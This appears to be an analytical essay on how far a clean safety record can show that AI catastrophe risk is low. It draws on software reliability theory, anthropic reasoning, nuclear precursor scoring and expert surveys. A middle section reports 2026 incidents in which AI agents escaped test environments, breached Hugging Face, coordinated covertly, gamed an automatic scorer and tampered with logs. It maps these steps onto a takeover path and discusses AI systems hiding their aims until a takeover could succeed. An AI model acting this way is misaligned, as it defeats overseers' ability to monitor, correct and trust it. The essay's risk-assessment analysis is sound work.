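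Butler and Finelli count any failure rate below one in 10 million per hour as ultra-reliable. The government's limit on the catastrophe rate, 0.1% a year, is about one in 9 million per hour, which is almost exactly where they think direct testing becomes infeasible.

Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to examine whether a developer could do better by fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault,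 possibly a worse one.

There is reason for caution when AI developers point to a falling number of incidents, because fixing common failures improves the systems, but the fault that could cause a catastrophe may almost never show up. Smaller failures and near misses are also evidence, but of a different kind from the absence of catastrophe.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other grounds for trust, such as good design methods, mathematical proofs and a company's past success. Combining these with a failure-free test raises confidence, but not enough to establish ultra-high reliability. When such a claim matters, they think it better to state openly how little the evidence can support, or to design the wider system so that safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. British nuclear guidelines took the second approach, and designers could never assume that safety software would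 fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checker that marked each answer right or wrong could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes as knowledge grows. They would now put more emphasis on the confidence behind a claim. An adviser who follows them would report both a rate and the probability that the true rate is no higher.

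### What a cautious assessor may claim

If the prior matters this much, an assessor needs a way to avoid relying on beliefs that nobody has defended. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and few people could justify all of those probabilities. They may be able to justify one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this goal." In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor starts from that statement alone, searches through every prior consistent with it, and reports the answer from the least favourable one.

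Suppose the assessor has a prior confidence θ that the rate is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to claim that it is below a looser bound p. Zhao and colleagues prove what the least favourable prior looks like. When there have been no failures, it puts all of θ at the goal itself and the remaining doubt just above p. A rate just above p makes the claim false, but it is low enough that a quiet record does little to expose it. For small rates, the confidence the assessor may claim after n quiet miles or years is approximately

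$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

One analysis of self-driving cars sets the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that a car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% confident beforehand needs 476 million. The classical method requires 275 million, so this cautious method can require less evidence if the assessor has good prior reasons to trust the car.

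The same formula applies to the adviser's problem. Suppose the adviser is 90% confident, on other grounds, that the rate is no higher than 0.01% a year, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%. The adviser would need about 830 years without a catastrophe, or about 3,300 if they started at 50% confidence. The ten quiet years so far raise the adviser's confidence from 90% to 90.1%. An adviser who could reach 95% by studying the systems and their safeguards would not need any quiet years.

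The assessor can't claim a rate lower than the goal, however many years pass without a catastrophe, because the starting statement doesn't specify how the probability is spread below the goal. Zhao and colleagues count this as a strength, because the assessor can claim only what the stated beliefs and the record justify, and anyone who wants to claim more needs further evidence.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to predicting whether software will complete its next tasks without failing. If an assessor starts with a flat prior over the failure probability and wants 99% confidence that the next 46 tasks will all succeed, a run of 4,602 tasks without a failure is enough. That is about a hundred past successes for each future one.

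Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities this prior gives to three broad ranges, and assume the worst about how the probability is spread inside each range. The required number of successes rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The smooth shape of the flat prior had taken the place of roughly nine-tenths of this evidence, though the assessor may never have meant that shape as a claim about the software. They acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability their own method also depends strongly on the partial beliefs it uses, so the assessor still has to defend those beliefs.

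### When the rate is changing

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. That is doubtful for AI, because developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones and people keep giving those systems more to do.

Suppose instead that the hazard has doubled every year. Most of the danger in the ten quiet years was then in the last few, so the whole decade provides only about as much evidence as two years at the latest rate. The 95% upper bound on last year's rate is about 1.5 per year, and next year's rate could be about 3, which means a 95% chance of catastrophe. If the hazard has halved every year, most of the danger was in the early years, and surviving them is strong evidence that the rate is now low. The upper bound on next year's rate is then about 0.15%. The adviser can't tell from the record which trend is right, because ten quiet years are consistent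 with both.

Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate makes testing even harder, because the tester has to estimate the rate separately at each point in time. For successive AI systems, each estimate may rely on only a year or so of experience.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how the safe record of an old version of a car affects the amount of testing a new version needs. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that version B is no more dangerous, B needs no testing of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs 19 million miles. At 80%, B needs 170 million miles, more than A did, because the assessor's strong prior confidence was in A's design and only part of it carries over to B.

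More evidence about the old version, A, can even reduce confidence in the new one, B. An extremely long safe record suggests that A was nearly perfect. In the worst case, the situations where A was best are also the ones where B is worse than A, so the long record makes it more likely that B is worse.

An assessor of AI would have trouble defending even 80%, because a more capable system can do more damage if it fails or is misused, and some failures may only become possible above a certain level of ability. At 50%, with the other figures unchanged, the formula caps confidence in the new version at about 44% before it has any record of its own, no matter how many safe years the old version has had.

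Counting generations instead of years doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If nothing is known beforehand about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after ten generations of AI without a catastrophe, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of causing one, or about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is probably too optimistic, because it treats each new product as a random draw from the same population as the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

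An AI system's surroundings can change while the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability differs greatly between users, and they say they know of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. If AI systems drafted documents for officials for ten years without a catastrophe, a government would learn little from that record about the risk in the first year the same systems controlled the power grid.

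### Why many copies do not make many trials

Someone might argue that the record is much longer than ten years if we count each copy of a model separately. If a million copies each run for a year without a failure, the record covers a million copy-years, and the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 3 per million copy-years.

But the million copies are also the source of the danger. If they all run again next year, the bound on their total risk is a million times 3 in a million, or 3 catastrophes a year. The rule gives the same bound after one year without a catastrophe anywhere in the world. Running more copies lowers the bound for each copy but raises the number of copies by the same factor, so the bound on the total doesn't change. If developers instead run ten times as many copies next year, the bound on the total is ten times higher.

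This calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, as light bulbs roughly do, but software copies share every design fault. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a weaker form of the problem, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job, hoping they won't all fail at once. In experiments, this made the combined system more reliable, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

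Copies of a single model are the extreme case of dependence. If a dangerous fault appears only during a war or a financial panic, a million copies that ran through a year with neither have not been tested for it, and they may all fail together when a war or panic comes. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly affected what a cautious assessor could claim.

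Running many copies of an AI system helps reveal faults that occur in one copy at a time, such as giving a wrong dose in an unusual medical case. A billion safe conversations are evidence about such faults, but they are much weaker evidence about failures that need many systems to go wrong together, or about situations that have not yet come up.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the past was. The problem is milder for a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, since most people would survive to record it.

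Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that destroy their observers, because people can only observe histories that left survivors. They call the histories that nobody could be alive to see the "anthropic shadow". In one of their examples, each period of history has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have no eruption, 50 survive one, and 450 are lost. Only 50 of the 550 surviving worlds, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their records, although the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

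Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, earlier applied this reasoning to the destruction of the whole planet. They argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that such catastrophes are rare, because people would find themselves on a planet that had survived even if most planets were sterilised every 10,000 years. They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival. The solar system's other planets have not turned into black holes or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than twice as old.

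This evidence can't rule out vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so it would arrive without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They reasoned that if such catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region of space was sterilised. From estimates of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that these catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

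Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this does not follow. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to last 4 billion years as one that formed early, so we cannot infer the rate from Earth's formation date. The argument works only if the same catastrophes would also have stopped a planet from forming at any time since the Big Bang, which asteroids and black holes would not generally do.

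Kent's objection defeats the argument as a general method, but the argument still seems to work for vacuum decay, because a region destroyed that way could form no new planets. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally cover disasters that people cause with new technology. We also have no other planets with AI developers to observe.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks there was no bias to correct (*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, 2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it applies to the wrong question. It gives the frequency that survivors should expect to find if they already know the true chance, but survivors have to estimate the chance from the frequency.

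Suppose a world has lasted 110 periods and its records show ten eruptions, all of which humanity survived. This record is more than a billion billion times as probable if the true chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 as it is if the chance is one half. The argument predicts that survivors will find eruptions in 1 in 11 periods when the true chance is one half, but a world with that chance would almost certainly have had far more eruptions and been destroyed long before 110 periods had passed. Given that there were ten eruptions, humanity's survival is no further evidence about how likely eruptions are, because the probability of surviving ten is 0.1¹⁰ whatever the chance of an eruption was.

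Thomas explains the appeal of the anthropic shadow with a story about fishing. A woman whose net has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so she can't learn from her catch whether the pond has small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the same way, humanity's survival is evidence that the danger was low, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on a discussion site, makes a similar case about observers who see a blue sky whose colour a catastrophe would have changed. They learn nothing about the risk from the colour that they didn't already know from their historical records.

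Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have survived to observe any catastrophe that ended it. The Martian can use the record as ordinary evidence about volcanic risk. A human with the same record knows one extra thing, "I am the human and not the Martian", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

The most contestable step concerns the number of observers. A safe world contains more people over its history than one that ends early, and some philosophers think that being alive at a particular time is evidence about how many people there will ever be. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such puzzles, and that someone flipping a coin need not ask how the result will affect the future population. He expects this to remain controversial. His basic point is that survival is evidence that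 an assessor has to count. That seems right to me as a matter of probability, and it does not depend on how the dispute ends.

The answer matters a lot for natural risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and if that record counts in full as evidence, it favours an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year over 1 in 14,000 by a factor of about a million. The adviser has only ten years with capable AI. Even if Thomas is right and those years count in full, the rule of three still allows an extinction rate of up to 30% a year.

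## What smaller incidents and near misses can show

A decade without a catastrophe can still include many smaller failures. A precursor is a smaller event or near miss that completes part of a path to catastrophe. Precursors happen far more often than catastrophes, so the adviser might learn more from them than from quiet years. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, pioneered a method for estimating a yearly rate from them.

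### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The NRC set up its precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core. The law requires plants to report failures of their safety functions. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a first screening removes about 85% of these reports. For events that need a full analysis, analysts use a computer model of the plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core and a probability for each failure. They mark the equipment that failed in the event as failed, leave everything else at its usual probability, and calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and it is a "significant" precursor if the chance is at least 1 in 1,000.

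One significant precursor happened at the Davis-Besse plant in 1985. The reactor lost its main supply of cooling water, the operators mistakenly cut off the emergency supply as well, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The operators recovered in time and the core was unharmed. The NRC scores this event at 1 in 100.

To get a rate, analysts add up the scores and divide by the time observed:

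$$\hat\lambda = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{T}$$

Here p₁ is the chance that the first event would have gone on to disaster, p₂ is the same for the second, and T is the number of years. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 gave a rate of severe core damage of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor per year. The 58 precursors of 1980 and 1981 gave 1.6 in 10,000, about a fourteenth of the earlier rate. Counting precursors alone would not have shown this improvement, because they had not become rarer. They had become much less dangerous on average, partly because plants had added protective features.

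A few events can also account for most of the total risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors for the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total estimated risk.

Suppose a regulator applies this method to AI, counts six precursors in a year, and judges that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. The estimate is 0.06% a year, which meets the government's limit of 0.1%. If the regulator had judged the chance to be 1 in 1,000, the estimate would be six times the limit. This judgment is more uncertain than the count. Six events in one year are consistent with a long-run average of about 2 to 13 a year, but two careful assessors could easily differ by a factor of 100 in the chance they assign to each precursor.

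The record can't settle that disagreement. If there are six precursors a year for ten years and none leads to catastrophe, the rule of three puts the chance per precursor below 3/60, or 5%. At six precursors a year, that bounds the yearly risk at 30%, which the adviser could already conclude from ten years without a catastrophe. Counting precursors improves on that bound only if someone has independent grounds for estimating how likely each one was to lead to catastrophe.

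Nuclear analysts have such grounds, because they have data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Sattison also thinks a precursor programme needs risk models mature enough for analysts to be confident that they include the possible accident sequences. An event that fits none of the modelled sequences is a sign that the models may be inadequate. AI has no comparable models yet, so an assessor has to rely on judgement for most of the sequence.

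### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The tests used AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Some agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate environments used an unapproved channel. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

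The table sets the attack against one possible path to an AI takeover.

| Step | Did the July attack complete it? |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue an aim that their developer did not authorise | Yes, though the aim was to pass a test |
| Agents in separate environments work together | Yes |
| They break into systems outside the company | Yes |
| They avoid detection | Partly |
| They keep running where nobody can shut them down | No |
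| They gain control of something that could kill hundreds of millions | No |
| They use it | No |

The fourth step is hard to score. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack but at first did not know who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it.

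Suppose four steps were left, counting the partly completed one. An assessor who gives each step a 10% chance, once the step before it has happened, scores the attack at 1 in 10,000. Another who gives each a 30% chance scores it at about 1 in 123. Their scores differ by a factor of 81, even though they may agree on every fact about the attack.

An investigation could help an assessor estimate the missing probabilities. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, METR thinks investigators should find out after such an incident whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

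Early accounts of an incident can also differ substantially from later findings. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigation published in August found that the agents had made a large joint effort to fool the scorer. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, but the second describes far more coordination. An assessor who had scored the attack in July would have needed to start again.

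It is also unclear how many precursors to count. The table of contents of OpenAI's technical report on the attack lists two earlier events. In May, agents used an internal tool in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July, agents compromised the same tool and caused an outage. An assessor could count the attack alone, all three events, or each of the 1,200 agents. Counting each agent is clearly wrong because the agents acted together. But treating the three events as independent would also count some of the same danger more than once if they had a common cause.

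Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A breach by an AI system completes the third step in the table, but it does not by itself establish that agents coordinated, hid, or could have kept running after someone found them. These disclosures therefore support the claim that AI systems at several companies can complete the early steps, but they provide much less evidence about the later ones.

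The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. These actions completed the first step and, unlike the breaches, can be expressed as a rate, about one for every six runs. But the testers chose the tasks and conditions. To estimate the yearly number of precursors from this result, an assessor would have to know how often people put AI systems in similar situations, and how often a system then acts the same way outside a test.

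### From small harms to large ones

Another approach is to skip the individual steps and extrapolate from the size of past harms. Large earthquakes are rare, but seismologists can estimate how often they occur from the frequency of small ones. An assessor could try the same with AI, starting from harms that are large enough to matter and frequent enough to forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is a possible starting point. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The experts' figure works out to about 4% a year if the yearly risk is constant over the roughly 24.5 years.

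Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Many events of this kind could cost $100 billion without killing 50 people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 4% refers only to deaths. The simplest extrapolation is a power law, in which the rate of events that kill at least x people is

$$\lambda(x) = 0.04 \times \left(\frac{50}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

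The exponent α sets how quickly events become rarer as they become larger. An event that kills 800 million people is 16 million times the size of the starting event, so small changes in α greatly change its estimated probability.

| Exponent α | An event ten times as large is | Yearly rate of an event that kills 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times rarer | 2.5 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times rarer | 1 in 100,000 |
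| 0.25 | 1.8 times rarer | 1 in 1,600 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 4,000, and nobody has the data to choose between them. Even if ten AI events had each killed at least 50 people, and an exponent of 1 best fitted their death tolls, the 95% confidence interval for the exponent would run from about 0.5 to 1.7. With a 4% chance of such an event each year, ten of them would take about 250 years.

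Smaller harms would provide data sooner, but their causes may differ from those of a catastrophe. For example, if most deaths from AI so far came from car crashes, an assessor could estimate the exponent for car crashes quite well. But no car crash can kill 800 million people, and an engineered pandemic has little in common with a car crash. A catastrophe might come from something that does not appear in the data on small harms, so a curve that fits those data well could still give the wrong risk of catastrophe.

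Estimates of how likely extreme events are can differ widely, even for a natural hazard with one well-understood source. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, compared estimates of the chance per decade of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859. David Roodman had fitted a distribution to recent storms and got 0.7%, with a range from almost nothing to 11.9%. Methods based only on how long ago the 1859 storm happened gave between 4% and 11%. If Roodman's central estimate were right, there would have been only about an 11% chance of such a storm in the past 165 years. The forecasters preferred the higher figures.

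The Samotsvety forecasters also estimated about a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a million people in at least one year out of ten, with individual answers from 1% to 40%. A power law would need an exponent of about 0.13 to get from LEAP's 4% a year to that estimate. Even the lowest individual answer, 1%, implies an exponent of about 0.37. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions and some Samotsvety forecasters counted wars that AI makes more likely. But these forecasters evidently did not see the largest AI disasters as scaled-up versions of small ones. An adviser who used an exponent of 1 to call the risk negligible would be rejecting that view without evidence.

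### What a count of incidents measures

Both methods need a reliable record of what has gone wrong. Nuclear regulators have one because inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties for hiding an event are severe. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute.

AI has no comprehensive system for reporting incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reporting laws as of May 2026. The European Union requires some developers and users of AI to report serious incidents, but its definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would include. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers and the most severe kinds of incident. Neither state requires public disclosure. The review found no other jurisdiction that requires incident reports.

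Public databases fill part of the gap, but they rely mostly on news reports. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims, notes that journalists favour novel or emotive stories and that a report can take months to reach a database.

The number of incidents in such a database is roughly a product:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{amount of use} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

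If people use AI 50% more, the number of incidents per use stays the same and the share reported halves, reported incidents fall by 25% while actual incidents rise by 50%. If use doubles, incidents per use fall by 30% and the share reported rises by half, reported incidents more than double even though each use has become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm by users in the United States. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of conversations rose from 2 to between about 10,000 and 110,000. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 described individual people. Most of the increase in conversations came from entries that covered many cases at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Some similar conversations may well have taken place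 in 2024 without being counted.

Researchers have tested a database of this kind against better records in only a few fields. For self-driving cars, Abraham, Chen and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press, with California's collision reports (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML). California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state's records had up to 22. The monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for late reporting raised it to 0.20 at best, which was not statistically significant.

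They then sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", first using the database and then using the state's records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of the 85 months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062. Identifying the phase of a risk is harder than detecting a large change in the number of accidents, but the database did barely better than chance even in a field that the press follows closely.

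Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage records to calculate incidents per mile. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile seemed to fall. They take this as a sign that growth in driving explains the incident numbers. This is plausible, but a fall this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.27).

They argue that experts can find what the statistics miss. By reading the individual reports, they identified when the company Cruise began and ended its service in California, and those dates matched two important changes in the state's data. However, they did the reading themselves, and they found changes in how many cars were on the road. Nobody has yet tested whether a panel of experts could use such reports to tell that the cars had become safer.

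If the adviser points to a falling number of AI incidents, the government should ask whether the share of incidents detected has changed. A developer could stage incidents and measure how many its monitors catch. If they caught 80% of staged incidents last year and 40% this year, a halving of reported incidents would be no evidence of greater safety. This check works less well for AI agents that hide their actions in ways the testers did not think to stage. The attempts in July to tamper with logs suggest that this is a real concern.

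A rising count of incidents is also ambiguous, and a government that treats every increase as bad news will give companies a reason to stop looking for incidents. But an increase that comes from more use still matters for the yearly risk to the world. If harm per use falls by 30% while use doubles, total harm rises by 40%. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", which is a sensible description of the safeguards, but the yearly risk of catastrophe may still have gone up.

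### Whether a takeover would give any warning

The main objection to relying on precursors is that an AI takeover might not have any. An AI system that could plan a takeover would have reason to behave well until it expected to succeed, because people would probably shut it down or retrain it after a failed attempt. Its record would look the same as a safe system's until the takeover began.

There would be no precursors at all, though, only if every earlier system with similar aims were also patient and good at hiding those aims. Developers build many systems of varying ability, so it seems more likely that some would act too early. The July attack is some evidence for this, because the agents could break into another company but still left investigators a large record of their messages. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, so the attack is weaker evidence of what agents would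 leave behind if they were trying to fool people.

Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. This can happen only if people notice the warnings and act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Developers who do respond may train their systems to stop the behaviour they caught without changing what caused it, which could make the next failure harder to see.

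The more of the risk that would come with warning, the more the absence of precursors should reassure the adviser. Suppose the yearly risk is 1%, half of it from paths that would almost always produce precursors first and half from paths that would produce none. If years of good monitoring find no precursors, the adviser could at best rule out the first half. The remaining 0.5% would still be five times the government's limit.

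Gradual disempowerment may leave no incidents to report, even if no AI system ever hides anything, because the handover of power can go smoothly.

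## Asking experts and forecasters

Since scoring incidents depends heavily on judgement, the adviser could instead ask knowledgeable people to estimate the chance of catastrophe directly. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting people's probability estimates and combining them. Several organisations have used it to estimate AI risk, and we can calculate a yearly rate from their results.

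### How an elicitation works

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament illustrates most of the choices organisers must make. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

Organisers start by choosing a panel. People who study AI risk know the arguments best, but many of them entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious. Superforecasters have strong records, mostly on questions that resolve within two years, but they may know little about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion that follows it, about 42% of the experts in the institute's tournament and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which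 has long treated AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. People who were asked in odds, with different examples of unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Experts who had already thought about the question were probably harder to sway, but the tournament did not test how much harder.

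Organisers of expert surveys can misreport what they measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) once asked panellists to predict how their colleagues would eventually describe the pace of AI progress, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a panellist who expects 30% of colleagues to call progress rapid may not think rapid progress has a 30% chance. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after critics explained the difference.

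Most elicitations then let panellists respond to one another. In the Delphi method, they answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again, so they can learn from colleagues without feeling pressure to agree with the most famous one. The tournament put people into teams and offered bonuses for persuasive arguments. However, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

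The last step is to combine the answers. If five experts give 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1%, the mean is 7.2%, and the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.7%. A government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean. The median protects against one careless or extreme answer, but it would stay at 1% even if the most worried expert had a good reason to raise their estimate from 30% to 90%.

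### The answers from four panels

In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe of some kind would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Nobody has updated these forecasts since October 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

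*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a more recent project, LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can see whether individuals have changed their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as an advantage over one-off surveys, where a change in who responds can be mistaken for a change of opinion.

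In the ninth wave of LEAP, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, the median expert gave 10% by 2100.

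The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel for estimates under different assumptions about the pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can at least match the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists both explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

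An MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method with a much wider definition of catastrophe. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to new weapons. For risks in their own field, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a future in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI, and again for one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective steps.

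Assuming no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability of at least 10% of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or copying themselves. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimate for this risk fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

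"Catastrophic" in this study means more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people), more than $100 billion in losses, or harms such as the global collapse of democracy. A $100 billion loss need not kill anyone, which may explain why environmental harm is among the five risks that stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That would be fair for a million deaths, but the published probabilities also include financial and political harms, so they can't be compared directly with a limit like HSE's.

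The probabilities for the 18 risks also can't be added together. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be 85%. If they overlapped completely, so that one disaster counted under every heading, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The experts weren't asked for the combined chance.

The highest estimates for this century come from the people most involved in AI safety. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

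The summit question did not specify AI as the cause, and attendees interpreted it differently. One put the risk of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The attendees were also a selected group, since people who think the danger is small are unlikely to lead organisations devoted to it.

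To compare the panels roughly, we can assume that the risk is constant over each panel's period. A probability P over T years then gives a yearly rate of −ln(1 − P)/T.

| Panel | Event | Probability | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
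| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of people by 2100 | 5% | 0.07% |
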